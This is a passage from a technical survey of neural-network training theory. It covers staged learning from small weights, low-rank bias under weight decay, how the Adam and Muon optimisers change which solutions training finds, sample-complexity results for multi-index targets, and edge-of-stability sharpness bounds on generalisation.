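Extra attention heads shorten the plateaus because, with more random draws, the largest starting values lie closer together. The theory also predicted a new kind of loss curve, in which the loss drops quickly before it shows plateaus. This happens when a linear network starts with large weights of low rank, which place it near an invariant manifold but far from any saddle.

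Not every network goes through stages. A tanh network is nearly linear while its weights are small, so its weights first grow with rank 1. But doubling the input of a tanh does not double its output, so rank-1 weights don't form an invariant manifold and nothing keeps the network near the one-neuron saddle. Zhang, Saxe and Latham expect tanh networks to generally lack saddle-to-saddle dynamics, which supports Saxe and colleagues' caution about their tanh result.

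Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved a related result for two-class classification with few conditions on the data. Their network has two layers and a very slightly smoothed ReLU, and is trained by gradient flow from tiny starting weights. While the weights are tiny, the neurons don't affect one another. Each neuron moves according to the same function of its direction, which is the average over the training set of the neuron's output times the label (+1 or −1). Neurons aligned with the directions where this function is most extreme outgrow the rest, which become negligible. Those directions depend on the data and not on the number of neurons, so early in training the wide network behaves like a small one.

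Tsoy and Konstantinov showed that, for data arranged like the XOR function, this simplicity gets stronger late in training, assuming that a certain four-neuron network converges. They do not treat it as an advantage, and suspected that features from the middle of training would transfer better to new tasks. Experiments on images that joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR10 picture supported this.

### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

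With many ReLU layers, even the first saddle is hard to analyse because the loss isn't smooth there. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) instead uses the fact that multiplying all the weights of an L-layer ReLU network without biases by a positive factor multiplies its output by that factor to the power L. From a small enough start, the direction of the weight vector therefore settles while the vector is still tiny. The weights then grow along that direction, at a speed that depends on the direction.

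The main theorem shows that, in the fastest escape direction, the squared singular values of layer ℓ other than the largest make up at most a share of order 1/√ℓ of the total. The second singular value is therefore smaller than the first by a factor of at least order ℓ^(1/4). Later layers are close to rank 1, and the ReLU has almost no effect in them. The first few layers can have higher rank.

The exception for early layers does occur. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points evenly around a circle and gave neighbouring points opposite targets. In a three-layer network, the fastest escape direction with rank 1 in every layer has speed 0.414, but a direction with rank 2 in the first layer has speed 0.5. Gradient descent found this faster direction more often in wider networks.

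The theorem's constants are so large that, if 0.5 is the highest speed for the eight points at any depth, the bound on the share falls below 100% only after about layer 115,000. The theorem is therefore more useful as a statement about the trend with depth, and experiments are a better guide to networks of ordinary size. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on MNIST from small weights, and its loss passed two plateaus. After the first, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant singular value appeared towards the end of training.

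They did not prove that gradient descent finds the fastest direction. They think wide networks usually do, but in the worst case this might require exponentially many neurons. What happens at the later saddles is conjecture.

### A small subspace for smooth activations

Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, studied how the weights change during training instead of the rank of the result. For a two-layer network with d inputs and K outputs, where K is less than half of d, they proved that the change in the first weight matrix is concentrated, in suitable coordinates, in a block with 2K input directions. These coordinates can be computed from the initial weights and gradient, which takes a single forward and backward pass. The theorem bounds how far the rest of the matrix can move in each step.

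The assumptions are strict. The second layer stays fixed, the loss is the squared error, the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and of equal variance), and the first layer starts as a small multiple of a matrix with perpendicular columns. The non-linear function must be smooth, like the GELU common in language models. With a ReLU, a single gradient step can move the rest of the matrix by a large amount.

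Xu and colleagues tested networks outside these assumptions. In four-layer networks with ordinary inputs and the usual classification loss, most of the change in each layer still fell in the predicted block. This concentration was weaker with Adam and Muon, two other training methods.

They also built a network that could train only inside the predicted subspace. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, a four-layer version with a 20-dimensional bottleneck had about 40,000 weights, compared with well over a million in the full network, and matched its test loss and accuracy almost exactly. A network of the same shape with a random subspace got stuck at a much worse solution. In a CIFAR10 image classifier, replacing the final layers with the small version again gave about the same performance when the whole network was trained, but was 5 to 10 percentage points worse when only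 those layers were trained. So the choice of subspace matters as well as its size, and the loss gradient at the start of training already contains most of the information about that subspace.

### Weight decay as a penalty on rank

Weight decay, like small starting weights, can lead to low rank. Under plain gradient descent, it is the same as adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. Its effect on the learned function depends on the function's representation cost, which is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of a given depth can compute it.

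For a deep linear network, the cost has an exact formula. Take one mode of strength σ and spread it over L layers with one weight each, so that the weights multiply to σ. If they are all equal, each is σ^(1/L), and the sum of squares is

L × σ^(2/L).

For a fixed product σ, equal weights have the smallest sum of squares, because the average of a set of positive numbers is never below their geometric mean. With σ = 8 and three layers, the sum of squares is 12 for the weights 2, 2, 2, 21 for 4, 2, 1, and 66 for 8, 1, 1. Adding the minimum for each mode of a matrix gives L times the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. The sum of these powers is the Schatten quasi-norm with p = 2/L, raised to the power p. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, state the theorem for full matrices. It holds whenever the layers are wide enough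 not to limit the rank.

With two layers, weight decay is therefore a penalty on the nuclear norm. With more layers, it becomes closer to a penalty on rank. Minimising the nuclear norm and minimising rank can give very different matrices. In the 4 × 4 completion problem of Li and colleagues, the completion with the smallest nuclear norm has singular values 202 and 198, while the rank-1 completion has a single singular value of 20,002.

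| Layers | Cost per layer, rank 2 (202 and 198) | Cost per layer, rank 1 (20,002) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 20,002 |
| 4 | 28.3 | 141.4 |
| 13 | 4.52 | 4.59 |
| 14 | 4.26 | 4.12 |
| 100 | 2.22 | 1.22 |

Of these two completions, weight decay favours the rank-2 one in networks of up to 13 layers and the rank-1 one from 14 layers on. Gradient flow from tiny weights reaches the rank-1 completion with only two layers, so the two mechanisms can lead to different completions of the same data.

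The formula identifies the solution with the smallest penalty, but training may not reach it. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) points out that the penalty is no longer convex with more than two layers, so gradient descent can stop at a solution with a larger penalty.

### Bottleneck rank

*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (Jacot, 2022) extended the idea to networks with ReLU-like activation functions. Such a network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, for which rank can be defined in two natural ways.

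- **Jacobian rank.** On each linear piece the function acts as a matrix. The Jacobian rank is the highest rank among these matrices.
- **Bottleneck rank.** This is the smallest number k for which the function splits into two steps with only k numbers passing from the first to the second.

The Jacobian rank never exceeds the bottleneck rank, but the two can differ. Suppose the inputs are points in the plane that lie on or outside a square with corners at (±1, ±1), and a function replaces any coordinate above 1 with 1 and any below −1 with −1. This moves every point to the edge of the square. Locally the output moves along a line, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But the edge is a closed loop, and a single number that varies continuously can't take a different value at every point of a loop, so the bottleneck rank is 2.

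Jacot proved that as the depth grows, the representation cost per layer tends to a value between these two ranks. The upper bound comes from a network whose first few layers compress the input to k numbers, whose middle layers pass those numbers on, and whose last few layers compute the output from them. Each middle layer adds k to the representation cost, since it needs k weights of size 1. The layers at the two ends add a fixed amount, which becomes negligible per layer as the depth grows. Jacot conjectured that the limit is exactly the bottleneck rank. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) proves similar limits for networks with residual connections, which add each block's input to its output.

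Strong pressure towards low rank can also do harm. In a linear model, a matrix of rank 1 usually cannot fit data from a matrix of higher rank, but a non-linear function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set. It projects the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, then maps each projected input to the right answer. If the true function has rank 3, weight decay in a deep enough network therefore favours a rank-1 function that fits the examples but has the wrong structure.

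Jacot's bounds suggest when this happens. In a network of depth L, a rank-1 fit has a weight-decay penalty of at most about L + C_N, where C_N grows without limit with the number of examples N. The true function, of rank k, has a penalty of at most about kL + C, where C does not depend on N. With enough data, the true function has the smaller penalty unless the network is extremely deep. The theory therefore suggests that weight decay recovers the true rank over a range of depths, and that this range widens with more data. Too strong a bias towards simplicity leads to memorisation here, so the lowest-rank fit does not always generalise best.

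Bantzis and colleagues describe the first escape in deep ReLU networks as half a bottleneck, with a few high-rank layers near the input followed by rank-1 layers. They conjecture that training from small weights then raises the bottleneck rank step by step, as it raises ordinary rank in linear networks.

### Shortest solutions, but only approximately

In linear regression, gradient descent from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest norm, but adding a single ReLU can break this rule. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier results in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*. If the training inputs are all perpendicular to one another, gradient flow still finds the smallest-norm fit. For arbitrary data it may not, and the known guarantee for a single neuron is only that the solution found is at most twice as far from the start as the nearest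 exact fit.

Lai and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which the inputs are random and have so many dimensions that they are nearly perpendicular. They trained networks of one or two ReLU neurons with the squared loss. The trained solution differs from the shortest one by a distance of order √(n/V), where n is the number of examples and V is the total variance of the inputs. With 100 examples and a million independent input coordinates of variance 1, √(n/V) is 0.01.

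The gap arises in the first step. A neuron with positive output cannot fit a negative label, so the best it can do is output zero on that example. At the start, the neuron is active on every example, and those with negative labels push its weights away from them. After the first step, it outputs zero on those examples, so they no longer affect its weights and nothing removes the extra push.

The distance is small, but the solution is also small, because fitting n nearly perpendicular inputs with labels of about 1 requires weights of length only about √(n/V). The distance therefore shrinks no faster than the solution does. The theorems also require the number of input dimensions to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of examples, and each neuron to be active on all the examples at initialisation.

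### Mini-batch noise and large steps

Most of these theorems leave out the large steps and small batches of ordinary training. Bantzis and colleagues list large steps and noisy gradients among the known ways to leave the lazy regime.

The model with a single mode and two weights, a and b, shows one way they can act. With step size η and current error e, a step changes a to a + ηeb and b to b + ηea. Squaring and subtracting gives

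new a² − new b² = (a² − b²) × (1 − η²e²).

Gradient flow keeps this difference fixed, but finite steps shrink it whenever there is an error, and larger steps shrink it faster. In training on batches, the shrinking can continue after the average error reaches zero, because the error on each batch can stay nonzero, for example when some labels are wrong. With a step size of 0.1 and errors of about 0.5, the difference shrinks by 0.25% per step, or by more than nine tenths over a thousand steps. The two weights therefore drift towards equal size, which minimises the weight decay penalty for a given product. Arora and colleagues had to assume this balance at the start of training. If the network can fit every example exactly, the errors reach zero and the drift stops.

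Large steps also rule out some solutions. At a perfect fit, the curvature of this loss is a² + b², and gradient descent overshoots unless η(a² + b²) is below 2. With a target strength of 1 and a step size η of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

### Adam and Muon

Adam and Muon, the two leading alternatives to plain gradient descent, both change the size of the updates. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. Muon works on whole matrices, setting all the non-zero singular values of a layer's update to 1, so weak directions move as fast as strong ones. Both also use momentum, which averages recent gradients.

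The choice of optimiser can change which solution training finds. For example, if the weights x and y must satisfy x + 2y = 5, gradient descent from (0, 0) finds (1, 2), the solution closest to the origin. A method that uses only the sign of each gradient component, which Adam resembles, moves along (1, 1) and ends at about (1.67, 1.67), the solution whose largest weight is smallest.

In classification, the corresponding idea is the margin, which is the output on the worst-classified training example after scaling the weights to length 1. The usual loss keeps falling as the outputs for the correct classes grow, so the weights grow forever and only their direction settles. Earlier work showed that gradient descent on many networks tends towards directions with a large margin, when length means the square root of the sum of squares.

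Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that Adam and Muon also favour a large margin, but with length measured by the largest single weight for Adam and by the largest singular value in any layer for Muon. Neither measure favours low rank. For example, among matrices with no singular value above 1, the one that best matches a gradient with singular values 3 and 1 has both singular values equal to 1. Under a limit on the nuclear norm, the best match has rank 1.

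The theorems apply to two-class problems with networks that are smooth and homogeneous, meaning that scaling all the weights by a factor scales the output by a fixed power of that factor. They also assume that the step size decays, that the weights converge in direction, and that Adam is run without the small constant that normally prevents division by zero. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum but may not be the maximum.

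To test this, Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images, until the loss fell to 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent reached the largest margin when the weights were measured by their ordinary (Euclidean) length, and Muon did when they were measured by their singular values. Adam and a method that uses only gradient signs reached the largest margins when the measure was the largest weight. The pattern also held for ReLU networks, but the theorems cover these only if the gradients settle down in a particular way, which they did not seem to do in those experiments.

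Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, studied what happens to the stages under a simplified Muon without momentum. In the one-mode model, each weight grows at a constant rate, whatever the strength of the mode, until the mode is learned. The table gives the time a two-layer linear network takes to half learn each of three modes, from a starting strength of 0.001. The units of time differ between the rows, so only the order within a row matters.

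| | σ = 3 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1.3 | 3.5 | 23 |
| Simplified Muon | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

With Muon, all the modes initially grow together and the weakest finishes first, so the network never passes through a low-rank stage. Dragutinović and colleagues proved that, for linear attention and under some assumptions about the starting weights, gradient flow learns one head at a time, while simplified Muon learns all of them at once. Muon is fast because it avoids the saddles, so it does not learn in stages.

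In three experiments they looked at the effect on predictions.

- **Shared structure.** A linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all for the same simple task. It trained on 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted the training pairs perfectly. SGD also got the unseen pairings right, with a hidden layer of effective rank about 4, the dimension of the task. Simplified Muon failed on most of them and ended with a much higher effective rank.
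- **Counting in cycles.** A two-layer transformer learned to continue sequences that step around the numbers 1 to 8. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. On the unseen step of −2, the model that SGD trained did almost as well as on 2, but the one that Muon trained did badly.
- **A misleading pixel.** MNIST digits came with one bright pixel whose position gave away the label. With a faint pixel, SGD relied on the digit for longer and scored higher than Muon on images without the pixel. With a bright pixel, Muon scored higher.

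The misleading-pixel result explains why earlier studies reached a different conclusion. SGD learns the strongest feature first, which helps if that feature is the right one. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) gives a counterexample using clusters of points for which the best boundary is curved. Gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network learned a straight boundary with a smaller margin than necessary, while Adam learned a curved boundary closer to the best one. The paper also reports that Adam performs better under some changes in the data, though it notes that a preference for simple functions can help when new data come from the same source as the training data.

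### If large models use other optimisers

According to Gronich and Vardi, nearly all large language models and vision transformers are trained with Adam, its variant AdamW, or Muon. DeepSeek-V4 was trained with Muon, and Dragutinović and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to train at that scale with SGD, because the runs become unstable. So the cleanest theorems about stages and low rank concern a method that is not used to train the largest models.

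These models still generalise, so learning one mode at a time cannot be a requirement for good generalisation, although it may help where it occurs, as in the task with seven inputs and outputs. An explanation that covers the large models has to rest on something that does not depend on the choice of optimiser, such as the architecture, the data, or a weaker bias that all the optimisers share.

Xu and colleagues' result is a candidate, since most of the change stayed in the small block even with Adam and Muon. But the block's size is twice the number of outputs, and a language model has one output for every item in its vocabulary. That is usually far more than half the width of its layers, in which case the theorem gives no limit.

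The Schatten formula depends on a penalty on the sum of squared weights, but AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Gronich and Vardi cite an analysis of AdamW on smooth models in which the weights end up as if the size of the largest one were capped. This is a different constraint, so the step from weight decay to low rank needs a new proof for AdamW.

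## Theorems that turn discovered structure into fewer training examples

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues' recovery theorem links low rank to correct predictions in matrix sensing. Theorists have proved similar results for two-layer non-linear networks. Some assume that the labels depend on only a few directions of the input, and others assume that the inputs themselves vary along only a few dimensions.

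### Targets that depend on a few directions

In a multi-index target, the label is

y = g(Ux),

where x is a list of d input numbers, the matrix U picks out r directions, and g is some function of the r numbers that result. The learner knows neither U nor g. If d is 1,000 and y = x₁x₂, for example, then r is 2, and the other 998 inputs are irrelevant.

Suppose the target is a polynomial of degree p = 4. A general polynomial of degree 4 in 1,000 variables has about 42 billion coefficients, while one in two variables has 15. A learner that knew the two directions the target depends on would have only those 15 coefficients to fit.

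A kernel method can't use this because it fits a weighted sum of features fixed before it sees the data. A lazily trained network does much the same. Without knowing in advance which input directions matter, the method needs features that cover all directions equally. With D equally strong features and n examples, gradient descent from zero searches only an n-dimensional space, which on average captures a share n/D of the true weights' squared length. A million examples would capture about 0.002% of a target spread over 42 billion coefficients. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) cites earlier proofs that kernel methods of this type need on the order of d^p examples to learn a polynomial of degree p, even if it depends on only a few directions.

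### What the first gradient step reveals

Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi proved that a two-layer ReLU network needs far fewer. Their inputs are Gaussian, with every direction equally likely, so the inputs alone hold no clue about U. Training has three stages:

1. Estimate the constant and linear parts of the target and subtract them from the labels.
2. Take one large gradient step on the first layer, with weight decay set so that the step also wipes out the starting weights.
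3. Draw new random biases (the constants added inside each neuron) and train only the second layer, with weight decay.

The second stage finds the structure. The network's output is zero at the start, so the gradient depends only on the target. For a neuron with incoming weights w of length 1, it is approximately a constant times

Hw,

where H is the d × d matrix of the target's average second derivatives. The target doesn't change along irrelevant directions, so its second derivatives there are zero, and Hw lies in the space of relevant ones. For y = x₁x₂, H has a 1 in row 1, column 2 and another in row 2, column 1, and zeros elsewhere. Then Hw = (w₂, w₁, 0, …, 0). After one step, every neuron looks almost only at the first two inputs.

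The same calculation shows why finding the directions takes about d² examples. When d is 1,000, each entry of w is about 0.03, so Hw has length roughly 0.03. The gradient measured on n examples has a random error of about √(d/n), spread over all 1,000 directions. This error falls to 0.03 when n reaches a million, which is d².

In the third stage the features vary only along r directions, so the second layer faces a regression problem in r dimensions. The proof finishes with a classical bound for networks with small second-layer weights. Damian and colleagues arrive at a total of about d²r + d·r^p examples. For d = 1,000, r = 2 and p = 4, ignoring constants and logarithms, the rates are:

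| Learner | Rate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel method | d^p | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Gradient descent, same data in both stages | d²r + d·r^p | 2,016,000 |
| Gradient descent, fresh data for the second layer | d²r + r^p | 2,000,016 |
| New task with the same two directions, first layer kept | r^p | 16 |

Almost all the examples are needed to find the two directions. Adding neurons doesn't increase the number of examples needed, and about r^p neurons are enough. The last row shows the benefit of discovered structure most clearly, because the number of examples needed for the new task doesn't depend on d.

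The constants can matter, though. The theorem includes a factor κ that grows when one of the directions is only weakly present in H. If κ is 2, the first term of the rate is multiplied by 4 and the second by 256, which brings the total to about 12 million.

Damian and colleagues tested the prediction with d = 10 and a target that depended on one direction. A quadratic term and a quartic term each contributed half of the target's variance. Gradient descent reduced the error in excess of the noise level to nearly zero, while two fixed-feature methods learned only the quadratic term.

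### How well hidden the direction is

The argument fails if H misses one of the directions. This happens when the target is z³ − 3z, where z is the input's position along a hidden direction. The function's average second derivative is zero, so the leading term of the gradient vanishes.

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, introduced the information exponent to measure this difficulty. They studied SGD that uses each example once and keeps the weight vector at length 1. The overlap m between the weight vector and the hidden direction is 1 when the two coincide and about 1/√N at a random start in N dimensions. The information exponent k is the power of the first nonzero term after the constant when the average loss is written as a power series in m.

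When the network is a single neuron with the same non-linear function as the target, and that function is a Hermite polynomial scaled to variance 1, the loss is 2 − 2m^k. The table uses N = 1,000, where the starting overlap is about 0.03.

| k | Target, before scaling | Slope of the loss at the start | Examples needed, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | 2 | N = 1,000 |
| 2 | z² − 1 | 0.13 | N log N ≈ 6,900 |
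| 3 | z³ − 3z | 0.006 | N² = 1,000,000 |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 0.00025 | N³ = 1,000,000,000 |

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that these counts, which are N^(k−1) for k ≥ 3, are correct up to logarithmic factors. When k is at least 2, nearly all the examples are needed to raise the overlap from almost zero to a noticeable value, after which a number proportional to N is enough to finish. Common functions such as the ReLU and the sigmoid have exponents of at most 2, but small changes to the function can sharply increase the number of examples needed.

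Damian and colleagues proved a related lower bound for targets that H misses. It applies to learners that use the labels only through averages of label × (function of the input), each known up to some error. Treating that error as sampling noise, they estimate that gradient descent needs at least d^(p/2) examples.

Much of this obstacle comes from how SGD uses the data. Later theorists who analysed gradient descent on a repeated batch found that, for many targets with high information exponents, the number of examples falls to nearly proportional to the dimension. The first step on an example shifts the network's output on that example by an amount proportional to its label y. On the second visit the gradient is again proportional to y, but it also depends on the shifted output, so it contains a term in y². For the target y = z³ − 3z, the square is

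y² = z⁶ − 6z⁴ + 9z²,

which does correlate with z² − 1. The repeated step therefore carries a signal of exponent 2 where the first had exponent 3. The lower limit no longer applies, because y² times a function of the input isn't one of the averages it covers. The information exponent thus measures the difficulty for one way of training, and not the amount of information in the data.

### Finding the structure under weaker assumptions

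Damian and colleagues trained one layer at a time, with a carefully chosen first step. *A Derandomization Framework for Structure Discovery* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2025) drops those conditions. Its theorem covers networks of any depth with all weights trained, any smooth loss, and very little weight decay on the first layer. The network must also be smooth, which rules out the exact ReLU. The theorem applies wherever training stops, if the gradient there is nearly zero and the loss does not curve downwards appreciably in any direction.

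The proof rests on the biases. An irrelevant input x acts as random noise inside a neuron, which computes some function of wx + b. Let c be the average curvature of the loss with respect to b. For Gaussian x, the slope of the average loss in w is exactly w × c. Weight decay of strength λ adds 2λw, so a stopping point must satisfy

w × (c + 2λ) = 0.

If the loss doesn't curve downwards in b, then c is at least zero, the bracket is positive, and w must be zero. By the same argument in matrix form, the first layer has no component along any irrelevant direction.

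If the bias is fixed, the neuron may need random variation in its input to reach the right average output. Tsikouras and colleagues show this with a target that always equals 1. With the bias frozen at zero, only strong weight decay brings w near zero, but a tiny amount is enough if the bias is trainable.

Tsikouras and colleagues' theorem concerns the loss averaged over every possible input, so the number of training examples doesn't appear in the main result. They explicitly do not try to guarantee generalisation, which they say would need further assumptions. Combining their conditions with a rate like Damian's remains an open problem.

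Their inputs are still Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, allowed the variance to differ between directions and to be much larger along one of them, the spike. They proved that the first-layer gradient of a two-layer network is then close to a matrix of rank one or two. One part points towards the inputs weighted by the network's current errors, so it carries information about the task, and the other points along the spike.

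Which part dominates depends mainly on the size of the spike. When the spike is large, the gradient follows it whether or not it has much to do with the labels. Sonthalia and colleagues estimated that MNIST has a large spike, and the gradient on MNIST followed it. After they added strong noise to the images, the error-driven part dominated. It also dominated, without added noise, on features that a pretrained network extracted from CIFAR10. A low-rank gradient is therefore weak evidence that a network has found what matters for the task, since it can arise simply because the inputs vary mostly in one direction.

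### Sharpness and the edge of stability

The other group of theorems starts from the size of the gradient steps. The sharpness of a point is the loss's curvature in the most sharply curved direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, explain why the step size η limits sharpness. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies a small displacement by 1 − ηλ, so the displacement shrinks only if λ is below 2/η.

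With a step size of 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. At a curvature of 19, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by −0.9, so the weights jump from side to side but close in on the minimum. At 21 the factor is −1.1, and the jumps grow. The same limit applies to the two-weight model with prediction ab, whose curvature is a² + b².

In experiments with gradient descent on the full dataset, sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability. When sharpness exceeds 2/η, the weights make growing jumps that push them towards flatter regions, which reduces sharpness again.

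Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, asked what this limit implies for two-layer ReLU networks trained with the squared loss. Their theorems cover every network whose sharpness is at most 2/η, however training arrived there, and even if it has not converged. For each neuron, let w be the incoming weights and v the outgoing one. The limit on sharpness implies

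sum over neurons of |v| × (length of w) × G ≤ 1/η − ½ + (R + 1)√(2 × loss),

where R is the length of the longest input. With a step size of 0.4 and a perfect fit, the right-hand side is 2. Smaller steps loosen the limit.

G contains the square of the share of training examples on which the neuron is active, multiplied by terms for how strongly it responds. Ignoring those terms, a neuron active on half of the examples is weighted 2,500 times as heavily in the sum as one active on 1%. The limit on sharpness therefore constrains neurons that respond to many examples but hardly affects those that respond to only a few, which are the ones a network would use to memorise individual examples.

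### Why the shape of the data matters

Whether a network can memorise in this way depends on how easily a plane can separate a few examples from the rest, which Liang and colleagues call the data's shatterability. A point deep inside a cloud of data is hard to isolate, because any plane through it leaves many examples on each side. A neuron that bends the function there must be active on many examples, so the limit on sharpness constrains it. Near the edge of the cloud the limit gives little control, and the proof uses only the amount of data that lies there.

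For data on a mixture of m-dimensional balls inside a d-dimensional space, Liang and colleagues proved that the generalisation gap is at most of order

n^(−1/(2m + 4)).

The exponent depends on m and not d, though the hidden constants may depend on d. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples if the data lie on lines (m = 1), and about 16,000 times as many if m is 5. The low dimension clearly helps, but the guarantee still improves very slowly with more examples.

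They also studied data with no preferred direction in a ball of radius 1, where a parameter α sets the share of inputs, ε^α, that lies within distance ε of the surface. They proved an upper bound on the gap and a lower limit on how well any such bound could do. The table applies both results in five dimensions.

| α | Share of data within 0.1 of the surface | Data needed to halve the upper bound | Data needed to halve the lower limit |
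|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 83 times as much | 2.3 times as much |
| 1 | 10% | 16,000 times as much | 8 times as much |
| 0.1 | 79% | 2 × 10³¹ times as much | 2 million times as much |

The upper and lower results are far apart, but both get worse as the data move towards the surface.

The guarantee doesn't hold for data on the surface of the sphere, because a plane can separate any single point from the rest, so a network can give each example its own neuron. Liang and colleagues proved that for any n distinct points on the unit sphere, with any labels between −D and D, some network with at most n neurons fits every label and has a sharpness of at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n. For 1,000 examples and labels between −1 and 1, this bound is 1.003, which is below 2/η for any step size η up to about 1.99. The labels can be random, so flatness alone doesn't prevent memorisation.

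Gradient descent does find such networks. Liang and colleagues trained the same network on 2,000 noisy examples in 50 dimensions, placed either on a sphere or on 20 lines through the origin. On the sphere, the squared error against the noise-free answers was 1.02, close to the noise variance of 1, so the network had fitted the noise. On the lines, the error was 0.07. Most neurons trained on the sphere were active on fewer than 10% of the examples, while many of those trained on the lines were active on 10 to 40%. In another experiment, with 20 lines in spaces of 10 to 500 dimensions, the error fell with more data at nearly the same rate in each space.

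They also compared 30,000 MNIST images with Gaussian inputs of the same dimension. One fixed network labelled both sets, with noise added to the labels. The trained network soon fitted the noise on the Gaussian inputs, but on MNIST it took orders of magnitude more steps before mild overfitting appeared. MNIST images don't lie exactly on a few flat subspaces, so the benefit extends somewhat beyond the theorem's assumptions.

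### The same function can be flat or sharp

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, challenged any explanation of generalisation based on flatness. In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the curvature of the loss. In the two-weight model, the curvature at (10, 0.1) is about 50 times that at (1, 1). They proved that nearly any minimum of a two-layer ReLU network has an equivalent one with arbitrarily high sharpness. The equivalent network generalises equally well, so high sharpness alone doesn't imply poor generalisation.

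A second measure of flatness is the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. For these networks, that volume is infinite at every minimum, so it can't distinguish solutions that generalise well from those that don't.

The objection rules out using the sharpness of a single set of weights to rank functions. It is weaker against theorems that assume low sharpness, because rescaling can't make every function flat, so a limit on sharpness also restricts the functions. In the two-weight model, the sharpness a² + b² is never below twice the product ab. With a step size of 0.1, the stability limit on sharpness is 20, so no choice of weights can stably represent a product above 10.

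The sum in Liang and colleagues' bound is also unaffected by rescaling. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves |v| × (length of w) unchanged, and G depends only on which examples activate the neuron and how far they lie beyond its boundary. Their result is consistent with Dinh's, but it holds only for suitable data, as the sphere example shows.

### From the theorems to ordinary training

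The two groups of theorems make nearly opposite assumptions about the inputs. Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions all have lengths close to 31.6, so they lie near a sphere, where the limit on sharpness does little to stop memorisation. For these inputs, Damian and colleagues' guarantee relies on a simple target and weight decay on the second layer. Liang and colleagues assume nothing about the target beyond bounded labels, so a small gap between training and test error doesn't mean that the test error is small. If the labels are random, a network with a small gap does badly on the training data too.

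CIFAR10 is a useful check on the first group. Its images have 3,072 input numbers, so d² is about 9.4 million, nearly 190 times the number of training images. The theorem can't explain success on 50,000 images unless much of the input space is already irrelevant before training, an assumption outside the Gaussian model. Deep networks' advantage over kernels is also far smaller than the ratio of d^p to d² suggests. Damian and colleagues cite a comparison on CIFAR10 in which a kernel method had more than 20% lower test accuracy than a well-regularised deep network. One likely reason the gap is small is that real images already vary mostly along informative directions, which also helps methods with fixed features.

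In practice, the stability limit also affects training less uniformly than a general push towards simplicity would. Kwag and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR10. When training reached the edge of stability, they copied the network and halved the copy's step size, which moved the copy away from the edge. They compared four groups of training images after equal amounts of training, measured as step size times number of steps.

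- **Faster at the edge.** The network learned unusual images with correct labels faster, and also typical images with wrong labels.
- **Slower at the edge.** It learned typical images with correct labels more slowly, along with images near the boundary between the classes.

Learning wrong labels faster is memorisation. With the cross-entropy loss, the usual choice for classification, the mislabelled images were the only group learned faster. Kwag and colleagues found similar trade-offs with other architectures and optimisers, though the effect weakened as the number of classes grew. The unusual images were partly artificial, because the team made them by shifting ordinary images away from the opposite class. The experiment measures how fast training fits each group, not the final test error, so it doesn't refute Liang's bounds. But it shows that staying at the edge can speed up learning of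 examples that a simple rule would not fit.

The assumption hardest to carry over to photographs is that a few fixed linear combinations of the inputs decide the label. Moving a cat a few pixels to the left changes nearly every linear combination of the pixels but not the label. If object recognition depends on only a few numbers, a network probably has to compute them through several non-linear layers, which a two-layer theorem about directions in the input can't describe.

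## Measurements of trained networks: where low dimension appears

The theorems do not cover deep image classifiers and language models, but researchers have trained and measured these networks. They have found low dimension in the path of training, the predictions, the number of adjustable weights a task needs, and the features and weights of single layers. In each case the structure could come from the data, the architecture or the optimiser.

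### Gradients that point in ten directions

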